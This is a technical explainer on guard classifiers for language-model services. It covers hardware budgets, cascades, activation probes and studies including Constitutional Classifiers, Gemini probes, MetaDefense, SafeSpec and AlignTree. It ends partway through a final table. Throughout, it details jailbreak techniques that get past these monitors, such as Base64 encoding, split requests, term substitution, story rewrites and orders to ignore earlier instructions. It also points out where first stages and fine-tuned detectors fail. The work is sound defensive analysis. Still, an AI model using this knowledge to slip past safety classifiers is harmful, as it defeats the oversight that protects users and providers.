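The following budget is for an invented chat service with a 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter guard that checks requests and finished answers.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million a day, or 11.6 per second | Assumption |
| Peak load | 4 times the average, or 46 per second | Assumption |
| Harmful requests | 0.1% | Assumption |
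| Requests blocked before the model answers | 1% of harmless, 90% of harmful | Assumption |
| Answer length and speed | 160 tokens at 40 per second, or 4 s | Length from *SentGuard*, speed assumed |
| Time per guard check | 0.03 s on average | Assumption based on Uber's figures |
| Guard capacity | 50 checks per second per accelerator | Highest load in Uber's test |
| Capacity of the answering model | 64 answers at once on four 80 GB cards | Assumption |

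At peak, almost every request needs two checks, or about 92 checks per second in total. Two accelerators could handle this at 46 checks per second each, and a third keeps the service within the tested load if one fails. A builder who planned only for the average of 23 checks per second would buy one accelerator, and peak traffic would be nearly twice the highest load in Uber's test. An overloaded guard starts to time out, and the service then either lets unchecked text through or blocks it.

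Each copy of the guard needs 16 GB for its weights. At 46 checks per second and 0.06 seconds for a slow check, about three checks are in progress at once. A burst of 16 checks at 4,096 tokens each would add about 9 GB of cache. The 25 GB total slightly exceeds a 24 GB card, so the builder needs a larger card or a limit on simultaneous checks.

The answering model has about 185 answers in progress at peak (46 per second for 4 seconds each). Handling them takes three copies of the model, plus one spare, on 16 cards in total. The three guards add 48 GB to the 560 GB of weight memory, or about 9%, but they increase the number of cards by 19%. The guard cards can be smaller and cheaper, so the cost should rise by less than 19%.

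With the guard, a harmless request that gets an answer takes 4.06 seconds instead of 4.00, and the average harmful request takes 0.43 seconds. Blocking harmful requests saves about an hour of answer-writing time a day, while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless requests saves about 11 hours. The builder shouldn't count the saved compute as a benefit, because most of it comes from blocking harmless requests.

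The largest problem with this budget is the time to first token, because users see nothing for about 4 seconds. Checking each answer in 16 pieces would show the first words after about 0.3 seconds, but each exchange would need 17 checks instead of two. At peak, that would mean almost 790 checks per second, which would require 16 accelerators at the same capacity. The number of accelerators needed would probably be lower, since the pieces are short and the guard can reuse its cache for text it has already processed.

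A guard designed to read each token once would need much less hardware. The service produces about 7,400 answer tokens per second at peak, and *HaloGuard 2.0* reports 2,705 tokens per second on one H100, so three H100s would be just enough. This estimate leaves out reading the policy and the requests, and it holds only if the answering model writes each answer no faster than about 42 tokens per second. The builder would also need a fourth H100 as a spare. If one of the three failed, the other two would each have to follow about 93 answers at once, and the published test stops at 64.

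## Reducing the cost with cascades and activation probes

The guard in that budget runs in full on every exchange, although nearly all of them are harmless. Large providers avoid this with a *cascade*, in which a check that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The first check can be an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads numbers the answering model has already computed. The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from Google. Both companies measured their own systems on narrow areas of harm, mostly weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The costs and refusal rates they report may not apply to a guard with a policy as broad as Llama Guard's.

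### Classifiers trained from a written policy

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's first system, which starts from a written policy, called a constitution, that lists harmful kinds of content and harmless kinds close to them. For chemical weapons, the constitution lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining school chemistry as harmless. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. The team then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and putting them into known attack templates. It adds ordinary harmless requests and trains two classifiers on the mixture. When the policy changes, the team can generate new training data without waiting for people to label it.

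The input classifier reads the request. It also learns to block requests that set up a code for the answer, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier. The output classifier reads only the answer, and after each token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the service stops the text. During training, the estimate after token $n$ is

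$$p_n = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_n) + \omega \max_{k \le n} \sigma(z_k)$$

where $z_n$ is the raw score and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. The weight $\omega$ rises gradually from 0 to 1, so training moves from the current score to the highest score so far. The highest score is what counts in use, since a service that has stopped an answer can't resume it when the next token looks harmless.

In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of trying to break a prototype, 183 active participants failed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in an area. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

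The improved version used a longer list of harmless categories and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, for both classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that in a test on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its own safety training, and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the model's failures, whereas Llama Guard stopped roughly half in Jiang and Pan's experiment. The comparison favors Anthropic's classifiers because they only had to cover chemical weapons.

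The 4.4% figure is also slightly too low for a service that streams its answers, because the test graded complete answers. In 117 of 10,000 attempts, the text a user would have read before the block was already harmful, so the real rate could be about a percentage point higher. In a week-long public trial in February 2025, 339 participants found one universal jailbreak.

On 5,000 random conversations from production traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations). The increase was not statistically significant.

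### Where the 23.7% came from

The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computing an answer. Sharma and colleagues worked this out from token counts and Anthropic's public prices, so it is not a measurement of running servers. In 1,000 sampled exchanges, the average input had $N = 19{,}323$ tokens and the average answer $M = 607$. The input classifier reads the first number of tokens and the output classifier reads the second, so

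$$\text{overhead} \approx \frac{q\,(N+M)}{p_{\text{in}}N + p_{\text{out}}M}$$

where $q$ is the classifiers' price per token read, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the answering model's prices for reading and writing. Assume \$0.80, \$3 and \$15 per million tokens, which is roughly what Anthropic charged at the time. The classifiers then cost 1.59 cents per exchange and the answering model 6.71 cents, an overhead of 23.8%.

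Most of this cost comes from reading long inputs. For a 500-token request and a 600-token answer, the overhead is about 8% at the same prices, so a builder would need to recalculate it with the service's own token counts.

### Judging the question and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing found two weaknesses in the separate classifiers. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through a longer, innocent text. Others got the model to replace dangerous terms with harmless ones, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't read the question. These attacks often make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one such attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce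 the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer alongside the question while the model is still writing. This took 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now read the answers. They then reduced the compute, first by using a cascade of two classifiers and then by using a probe as the cascade's first stage.

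For each design, paid testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The table also shows how many such attacks the testers would have found at the old system's rate per query.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Expected at the old rate | Compute (old system = 100) | Refusals in production |
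|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 4.2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 in 569,000 | 10.6 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The three newer designs together had 8 vulnerabilities, where about 19 would be expected at the old rate, so judging the whole exchange probably helps. The counts are too small to rank the newer designs. At the old rate, the exchange classifier alone would have two or fewer vulnerabilities by chance about one time in five. Some of the tests also used different answering models, questions and payments to testers.

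### What a cascade costs

If $c_1$ is the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the costly one and $e$ the share of traffic that the cheap check escalates, the average cost per exchange is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Anthropic's cascade ran a small classifier on all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to a second classifier. The first was about a third of the size and cost of the second. If the second classifier costs 1 per request, the cascade costs $0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$ on average, which is 2.3 times cheaper than running the second classifier on everything. The reported saving over the exchange classifier was larger, a factor of 5.4, but an updated model and better serving software alone accounted for a factor of 3.

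The first stage makes up 77% of that 0.43, so the obvious next step is to replace it with a probe, which takes almost no compute. Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, which brings the average down to about 0.055. This further eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

The first stage can flag this much because it only escalates exchanges and never refuses them. In production, the system refused fewer than 1 in 100 of the escalated exchanges. A broad policy would probably cause the first stage to flag more ordinary traffic. If a probe for 14 categories of harm escalated 30% of exchanges, the cost would rise to 0.30, and the saving would be much smaller but still useful. The second stage also needs spare capacity, because a burst of attacks that raised escalations from 5.5% to 22% would quadruple its load.

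### How the probe works

As the answering model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations. Anthropic's probe joins the lists from all the layers into one, $\psi_t$, and computes a weighted sum:

$$z_t = W^{\top}\psi_t + b$$

A high $z_t$ is a sign of harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter guard needs 8 billion.

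The difficulty lies in training, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and the probe shouldn't learn that its opening is a sign of harm. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a block, and weight the training loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

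where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ (they used 1). If the opening of an exchange scores −3 and a later passage scores +2, the opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the later passage 99.3%. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the probe's most confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than either alone, probably because their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. In the final system, an escalated exchange gets the score $0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$. A harmless chemistry question with a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would get a combined score of −0.25, so a low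 classifier score can cancel a false alarm from the probe.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that this system would take roughly 1% of compute if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old classifiers' compute, not the answering model's. Opus was one of Anthropic's larger models, so the same second stage would take a larger share of compute with a smaller model.

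The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode. Anthropic describes it as the rate on harmless queries, but the paper describes it as the share of all queries that the system would have refused, so the false refusal rate may be a little lower. Anthropic's reported 87% drop is relative to the 0.38 percentage points from the 2025 test. The old design refused 0.073% in the newer paper's table, which makes the drop about a third.

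A probe needs access to the activations, so a company that rents its answering model can't add one. The probe also has to fit that model's weights, and these change when a customer fine-tunes the model. Anthropic's tests covered only prompt attacks, so a provider that hosts fine-tuned models should check whether the original probe still works on each one.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because they can look much like requests for help defending a system. The probes use activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the request, and don't use the answer.

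Long prompts were the first problem, because the simplest probe averages its scores over every token. If a harmful request of 100 tokens sits in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, and the probe scores each harmful token +5 and every other token −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest one, which would be +5 in this example.

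They trained these probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input as well. The table shows error rates in percent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate prompted classifier for comparison:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
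|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, simple average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Probe, learned weighting | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Probe, highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

The new design solves most of the length problem without training on long prompts, which would have cost 22 times as much. It needs care, because a very long prompt has many tokens and any of them could score high even if the prompt is harmless. One variant that kept only the highest-scoring token flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

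The selected probe did worse when the form of the request changed, missing a quarter of attacks spread over several turns and over 40% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Its overall error is still only 2.6%, because Kramár and colleagues' formula gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. That weighting may suit a service where attacks are rare, but a builder who looked only at the overall error would not notice how many of these attacks the probe misses.

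Google's cascade uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows requests that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At one setting, the probe sent 8% of requests to Flash, and the combination had a lower overall error than either model alone. At another, the combination did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which implies that the probe sent Flash only about 2% of requests. The error bars mostly overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better accuracy. Because the probe can block requests on its own, no second check corrects its confident false alarms.

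Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods give little protection against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A small check on the text alone

A builder without access to activations can use a small text classifier as the low-compute stage. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that first decodes any Base64 text in a request. An embedding model with 33 million parameters then turns the request into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. An ordinary classifier, such as a set of decision trees, converts the list into a probability of harm, and the system blocks requests that score 0.25 or above.

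In the main test, the best classifier caught 95.9% of 2,568 harmful prompts from collections that weren't in its training data. It caught all 60 prompts with meaningless suffixes added by an automated attack. It also caught all 100 prompts in Base64, but would have caught only 7 of them without the decoding step. It caught none of the 60 prompts from DrAttack, which hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking structure.

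Ahmed and colleagues report inconsistent results. They say that lowering the threshold to 0.03 catches every DrAttack prompt and flags none of 2,000 harmless ones, but they also report that most DrAttack prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, which is below that threshold. The precision they report at the higher threshold also implies that the classifier wrongly flagged about 124 of the harmless prompts, and a lower threshold would flag at least as many.

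Reflex-Guard's speed claim also needs correcting. The advertised 37.6 milliseconds leaves out some overhead and belongs to a slightly less accurate classifier than the one that caught 95.9%. That more accurate classifier averaged 70 milliseconds in the full pipeline, and its slowest 1% of requests took over 460. The 255 milliseconds quoted for Llama Guard 2 comes from earlier work on other hardware, and Uber's guard ran faster than Reflex-Guard on Uber's own accelerators. Reflex-Guard's small size may still suit a service with cheap hardware, but these figures are weak evidence that it would be faster than a well-run guard.

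### What the first stage misses

DrAttack shows the main weakness of a cascade. If Reflex-Guard were the first stage at its default threshold, none of those 60 prompts would reach the second stage, however good that was. Let $m_1$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage passes and $m_2$ the share of the escalated ones that the second stage passes. If only the second stage can block, then

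$$\text{miss rate} = m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2$$

If the first stage misses $m_1 = 5\%$ of harmful exchanges and the second misses $m_2 = 10\%$ of those it receives, the cascade misses 14.5%, and it would still miss 5% with a perfect second stage. A harmful exchange gets through a cascade if either stage misses it, whereas a harmful answer gets through a safety-tuned model with a guard only if both fail. Cascades also keep false refusals low, because they refuse a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it.

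Anthropic set the first threshold in its two-classifier cascade low enough to flag the "vast majority" of attacks from its own earlier testing. This gives good protection against similar attacks but is weaker evidence of protection against new ones. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say which stage failed.

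A builder could look for harmful requests that the first stage misses by sending a random 1% of the traffic it passes to the second stage. This adds little compute but finds misses slowly. If 1,000 of a million daily requests are harmful and the first stage misses 5% of them, 50 get through each day, and the sample would contain one about every two days. Running saved attacks through the first stage alone is much quicker, and the held-out test described earlier for guards also works here.

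## Choosing between a stack and a single-model defence

The cascades at Anthropic and Google still need a second model for suspicious exchanges. A single-model defence does not, because the provider either trains the answering model to stop harmful answers or adds a small classifier that reads that model's activations. Some of these defences stop more attacks than Llama Guard and use less memory. But most of the results come from researchers testing their own methods, and only one of the four studies discussed here includes a fine-tuning attack.

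### How MetaDefense checks its own answers

MetaDefense, which had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the stack in every row of Jiang and Pan's comparison, uses the answering model as its own guard. The application asks the model for a label before the answer and again at intervals while the model writes:

1. The model reads the request, and the application keeps the key-value cache.
2. The application appends a short question asking whether the request is harmful or harmless, and compares the probabilities of those two words as the next token. If "harmful" is more likely, the user gets a stock refusal.
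3. Otherwise, the model writes $k$ tokens of its answer.
4. The application appends a similar question about the answer so far. If "harmful" is more likely, it stops the answer and adds a safety notice. If not, it sets a new $k$ and returns to step 3, until the answer ends.

The gap between checks depends on the last label:

$$k = \gamma \, P(\text{“harmless”})$$

With the suggested $\gamma = 32$, the next check comes after 30 tokens if the probability of "harmless" is 0.95, and after 19 if it is 0.60. The model continues only when "harmless" is more likely than the alternative, so the gap between checks should stay between 16 and 32 tokens if those two words take nearly all the probability. A 160-token answer would then get about 5 to 10 checks, each of which reuses the cache and processes only the short question. A smaller $\gamma$ lowered the ASR and stopped harmful answers sooner, but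 slowed down harmless ones.

When an answer check fails in the published algorithm, the user still receives the partial answer, including the piece that triggered the block. A builder should fix this flaw, and holding back each piece until its check passes would do so. This would delay the first words by 0.4 to 0.8 seconds for a model that writes 40 tokens per second.

To train the request check, Jiang and Pan insert the question and the correct label between each request and its answer. For the answer check, they cut each answer at a random point and insert the question and label there. The model then learns to predict the whole text, including 2,500 harmful answers that follow the label "harmful". This training doesn't teach the model to refuse consistently, so the protection depends heavily on the application reading the label and stopping the exchange.

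The ablation shows how much each check contributes. These are ASRs in percent on LLaMA-2-7B, averaged over the three customer tasks:

| Checks in use | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| Answer only | 25.1 | 10.4 | 32.8 | 26.6 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 |

Most of the protection comes from the request check. Adding the answer check stopped about half of the remaining prefix-injection attacks but only 4% of the remaining role-play attacks. On its own, the answer check stopped a much larger share of role-play attacks, given that the untreated model gave harmful answers to 78% of them. The two checks probably miss many of the same exchanges because the same weights produce both labels. A separate guard that reads the answer might catch more of them, but Jiang and Pan didn't test that combination.

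The answer check also has less suitable training data. Only a quarter of its examples are labelled "harmful", compared with half for the request check, and cutting an answer at a random point can leave a harmless opening with that label. The partial answers that users receive may also count as successful attacks, which would make the answer check look worse than it is.

The request-only figures may be slightly too high. For every template, they equal the average share of harmful requests that the check missed, to one decimal place. Either the model gave a harmful answer to every request that got past the check, or Jiang and Pan counted each miss as a successful attack.

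The request check flagged no harmless news or maths inputs. It flagged 0.23% of the sentences in the sentiment task, and 1.38% after fine-tuning with the role-play template. As with the stack, these narrow tasks are weak evidence about false refusals in general.

MetaDefense's advantage over the stack is also weak evidence for using one model. Jiang and Pan trained both MetaDefense and a separate classifier on the provider's own set of harmful requests, and the classifier did even better than MetaDefense on LLaMA-2-7B. The training data probably explains more of MetaDefense's advantage than the number of models does.

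### A safety head against a small guard

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) more directly compares a detector inside the answering model with a separate guard. Its method builds on speculative inference, in which a small draft model writes the next piece of an answer and a large model checks its quality. The method adds a *safety head*, a two-layer network that reads the large model's activations during this check and scores the text so far. The head has about 13 million parameters for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 33 million for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

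When the head gives a low score, the application removes the latest piece of the answer, inserts a sentence telling the model to check for harm and refuse if necessary, and has the draft model write 20 alternatives. It keeps the alternative with the highest safety score from the head. As with repeated attack attempts, more tries raise the chance of at least one success. If each alternative has an independent 10% probability of being safe, at least one of the 20 will be safe 88% of the time, but if the probability is 1%, this falls to 18%. The inserted sentence helps by raising the probability that each alternative is safe. The calculation leaves out the head's mistakes, so a harmful alternative that it wrongly scores as safe can still reach the user.

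The separate guard in the comparison is the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the complete answer and replaces it with a refusal if it finds harm. The table gives the average ASR over seven attacks and the false refusal rate on XSTest, both in percent:

| Defence | Qwen3-32B: ASR | Qwen3-32B: false refusals | DeepSeek 70B: ASR | DeepSeek 70B: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
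| None | 65 | 1 | 51 | 5 |
| Separate guard, blocks | 2 | 22 | 3 | 25 |
| Safety head, blocks | 1 | 73 | 2 | 64 |
| Safety head, one retry | 27 | 8 | 16 | 11 |
| Safety head, 20 alternatives but no warning | 44 | 6 | 45 | 7 |
| Full SafeSpec | 7 | 10 | 7 | 12 |

The separate guard let through fewer attacks than the full method but refused about twice as many harmless requests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues prefer their own method's trade-off. That seems reasonable for a general chatbot, but the guard might be the better choice for a service that could help someone build a weapon.

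The third row matters more for choosing a detector. When the guard and the head only block, both stop almost all attacks, but on Qwen3-32B the head refuses 73% of the harmless requests and the guard 22%. The separate guard is therefore a much better detector, and SafeSpec's low false refusal rate comes from its retries. Letting the model try again after a separate guard flags an answer might also reduce the guard's false refusals, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

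The head's training data may explain its many false alarms. The harmless examples came from only 50 XSTest prompts, while the harmful ones came from more than 1,000. About half of the harmful prompts used a nested-fiction template, so the training data already covered one of the seven test attacks. SafeSpec doesn't need a separate guard to run, but its training relied on labels from one, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

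On ordinary reasoning tasks, SafeSpec ran 2.06 times as fast as the large model alone, compared with 2.14 times for the same speculative method without the safety head. Under attack, it ran at 0.87 times the speed of the large model alone because it started the retry procedure an average of 3.8 times per prompt. By contrast, a guard that blocks requests before the model answers saves time on attacks. A service that expects many harmful requests should account for this difference when planning capacity.

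### A classifier that combines several layers

Goren, Katz and Wolf (2026), in *AlignTree*, use activations to block a request before the model answers. Their classifier starts from a *refusal direction*, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. It then measures how far a new prompt's activation $h$ lies along that direction:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}} \qquad \text{score}(h)=\frac{h\cdot r}{\|r\|}$$

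Suppose each activation has only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction (2, 0). A prompt at (2.8, 5) scores 2.8 along this direction, close to the harmful average of 3. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages. In practice, Goren and colleagues calculate many candidate directions and keep the one that most affects refusals when added to or removed from the activations.

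The method also trains a small non-linear classifier for each of eight token positions in every layer and keeps the most accurate ones. For a 32-layer model, that means training 256 classifiers and keeping 16. A set of 50 shallow decision trees then combines their outputs with the 32 refusal scores, one for each layer, into a single score for the request.

The threshold strongly favours avoiding false alarms. Goren and colleagues choose the one that maximises

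$$F_{0.2} = \frac{1.04\,PR}{0.04\,P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and $R$ is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags. A threshold with $P = 0.99$ and $R = 0.60$ scores 0.97, while one with $P = 0.90$ and $R = 0.95$ scores only 0.90. The rule would therefore accept missing 40% of harmful prompts to avoid some false alarms. A builder worried about severe harm should change it.

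The table gives ASRs in percent without and with AlignTree:

| Model | Malware requests | Orders to ignore earlier instructions | Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Genetic search (AutoDAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 91 → 4 | 50 → 41 | 51 → 6 | 48 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 → 5 | 43 → 18 | 14 → 9 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 → 10 | 50 → 40 | 36 → 10 | 6 → 1 |
| Other prompts from the same source in the training data? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

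AlignTree did worst on prompts that tell the model to ignore earlier instructions, an attack type missing from its training data. As with separate guards, good results on familiar attacks don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar ones. The set of malware requests wasn't in the training data either, but AlignTree still caught most of those that Qwen would have answered, perhaps because the general harmful requests it was trained on include similar ones.

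AlignTree added no refusals on four sets of common-sense and science questions. These questions hardly resemble harmful requests, so they are an easy test. XSTest is a harder test, but Goren and colleagues used it for training.

The study doesn't show whether AlignTree is better than Llama Guard. Its summary table lists both as having a "low" attack success rate, but its experiments don't include Llama Guard. The study is also inconsistent about speed, describing the added time as negligible in the results and "non-negligible" in the conclusion.

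### Circuit breakers and two separate guards

The best independent comparison is a systematic review by Xu, Hu and colleagues, which tested five existing defences against 13 attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. One of the defences, *circuit breakers*, is a true single-model defence. It fine-tunes the model to redirect its activations when it begins to produce harmful text, which disrupts the answer, while keeping its activations for ordinary text close to the originals.

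Hidden State Guard, another defence in the test, is a separate guard, because the review classifies it as a filter that works with closed models and needs an additional language model, and it adds 5.9 GB of memory. It therefore classifies requests by its own activations rather than the answering model's, and its results count in favour of a stack.

The table averages the review's published rates over the 13 attacks. "Share stopped" is the percentage of successful attacks that the defence prevented.

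| Defence | Share stopped, Mistral | Share stopped, Llama | Extra memory (GB) | Extra tokens | Extra delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 31% | 91% | 0 | 87 | 1.36 |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 15.3 | 636 | 0.82 |
| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 5.9 | 298 | 3.23 |
| Aligner, which rewrites answers | 45% | 39% | 5.9 | 2,279 | 29.68 |

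Circuit breakers did about as well as Llama Guard on Mistral and better on Llama, without any extra memory. This is the strongest evidence here for a single-model defence, because Xu, Hu and colleagues developed neither method. The separate Hidden State Guard did better than both, but took longer.

The reminder adds very little overhead and did very well on Llama, but it stopped fewer than a third of otherwise successful attacks on Mistral. Xu, Hu and colleagues suggest that it works less well on Mistral because the model's safety training is weaker. A reminder is easy to try, but a good result on one model may not carry over to another.

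The memory figure for Llama Guard matches a model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit precision, so the review probably used version 2 or 3. The review classifies Llama Guard as a request filter, and checking the answers might have stopped more attacks. Circuit breakers add no processing step, so their small delay could be noise or come from longer answers.

The averages also hide large differences between attacks. Each cell gives the share stopped on Mistral and then on Llama, in percent:

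| Attack | Circuit breakers | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 47 / 76 | 25 / 0 | 96 / 97 |
| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 69 / 61 | 59 / 27 | 99 / 100 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 68 / 96 | 33 / 36 | 100 / 100 |
| Requests inside code (CodeAttacker) | 80 / 29 | 96 / 93 | 100 / 100 |
| Requests split into parts (DrAttack) | 23 / 97 | 56 / 67 | 100 / 100 |
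| Less common languages (Multijail) | 86 / 78 | 87 / 72 | 20 / 49 |
| Several turns (ActorBreaker) | 63 / 24 | 21 / 52 | 32 / 46 |

On Llama, circuit breakers stopped most PAIR attacks while Llama Guard stopped none. Llama Guard stopped 93% of attacks that hid requests in code, while circuit breakers stopped 29%. Using both should therefore protect the model against more kinds of attack than either alone. Xu, Hu and colleagues leave such combinations as an open problem.

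Hidden State Guard's near-perfect scores may come partly from recognising the unusual form of the attacks, and the review didn't test it on harmless requests in the same templates. It caused little or no loss of accuracy on maths and logic questions, but these look nothing like attacks. It also did poorly on translated requests and multi-turn conversations, so a service with users in many languages shouldn't choose it based on its average score.

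### Fine-tuning aimed at the detector

None of the four studies tested a customer's fine-tuning file that directly trained a defence to give the wrong verdict. This is a serious gap for a provider that hosts fine-tuned models, because a customer's training job can change the weights or activations that a single-model defence depends on.

Jiang and Pan came closest to testing an attack on the label. In one test on Qwen-2.5-3B, the customer's harmful examples included statements that the request and the answer were harmless. MetaDefense still had an attack success rate of at most 0.2%, so the misleading statements didn't defeat it, at least for direct requests. But the examples didn't train the model to answer the checking question incorrectly, which would attack the label more directly.

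MetaDefense also resisted larger attacks that were not aimed at the label. When 30% of the examples in the customer's file were harmful, its ASR was 1.0% for prefix injection on LLaMA-2-7B. On Qwen, its ASR stayed below 2.5% after 100 passes over the file. However, in Jiang and Pan's default setup, the learning rate for customer fine-tuning was one-fiftieth of the rate for safety training. A provider that lets customers choose a higher rate should repeat these tests at the highest rate it allows.

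SafeSpec and AlignTree have a different weakness. A customer's fine-tuning wouldn't change their classifiers, but it would change the activations the classifiers use as input. Neither study fine-tuned the answering model after training its classifier. The earlier evidence that harmful and harmless prompts remain separable after an attack came from newly trained classifiers, so it doesn't show that an existing classifier would still work. The review by Xu, Hu and colleagues excludes fine-tuning attacks, so its good results for circuit breakers don't apply here.

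A provider might avoid the problem without loading a second full model. Jiang and Pan use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The provider could switch off the customer's added weights during the safety checks and switch them back on for the answer, so the labels would come from weights the customer never trained. The model would have to process the text twice, because its intermediate results differ with and without the added weights. None of the four studies tested this arrangement, but it seems well worth trying for a provider short of memory.

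### Memory, speed and upkeep

The memory saved by using one model depends on the size of the guard it replaces. In Jiang and Pan's experiment, the guard was as large as the answering model, so MetaDefense avoided doubling the memory. In the SafeSpec comparison, the separate guard's weights would need about 1.2 GB in 16-bit precision, compared with 64 GB for Qwen3-32B, so removing the guard would save less than 2%. SafeSpec's own draft model needs about 3.4 GB, although a service that uses speculative inference would already have one.

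A separate guard can also stop early, either by blocking a request before the answer begins or by checking the answer as it streams. But each MetaDefense check adds only a short question to text the model has already processed, while a separate guard has to process the policy, the request and the answer itself. MetaDefense could therefore save a lot of computation in long conversations with frequent checks.

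A separate guard is easier to maintain. A builder can often change the guard's policy by editing its prompt, or replace the guard without touching the answering model. With MetaDefense, the provider's definition of harm is in the answering model's weights. Changing that definition means repeating the safety training, and probably every customer's fine-tuning job too, because those models started from the old weights.

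Activation classifiers are easier to update, but each answering model needs its own. The best design can also differ between models, so a team that replaces its answering model can't assume its old design will still work. On Gemma, a version of AlignTree with linear classifiers had an attack success rate of 8% on malware requests, compared with 10% for the standard version. On the small Qwen model, the linear version's rate was 61% and the standard version's was 4%.

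One guard can also serve several models. Five 7-billion-parameter models need 70 GB of memory in total, and a shared 8-billion-parameter guard adds 16 GB, or 23%, provided one copy can handle the traffic. But an attacker who finds wording that gets past the guard in one service can get past it in all five.

### A choice for each situation

The table gives a starting point for five common situations:

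| Situation | Start with | Main reason | Test before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
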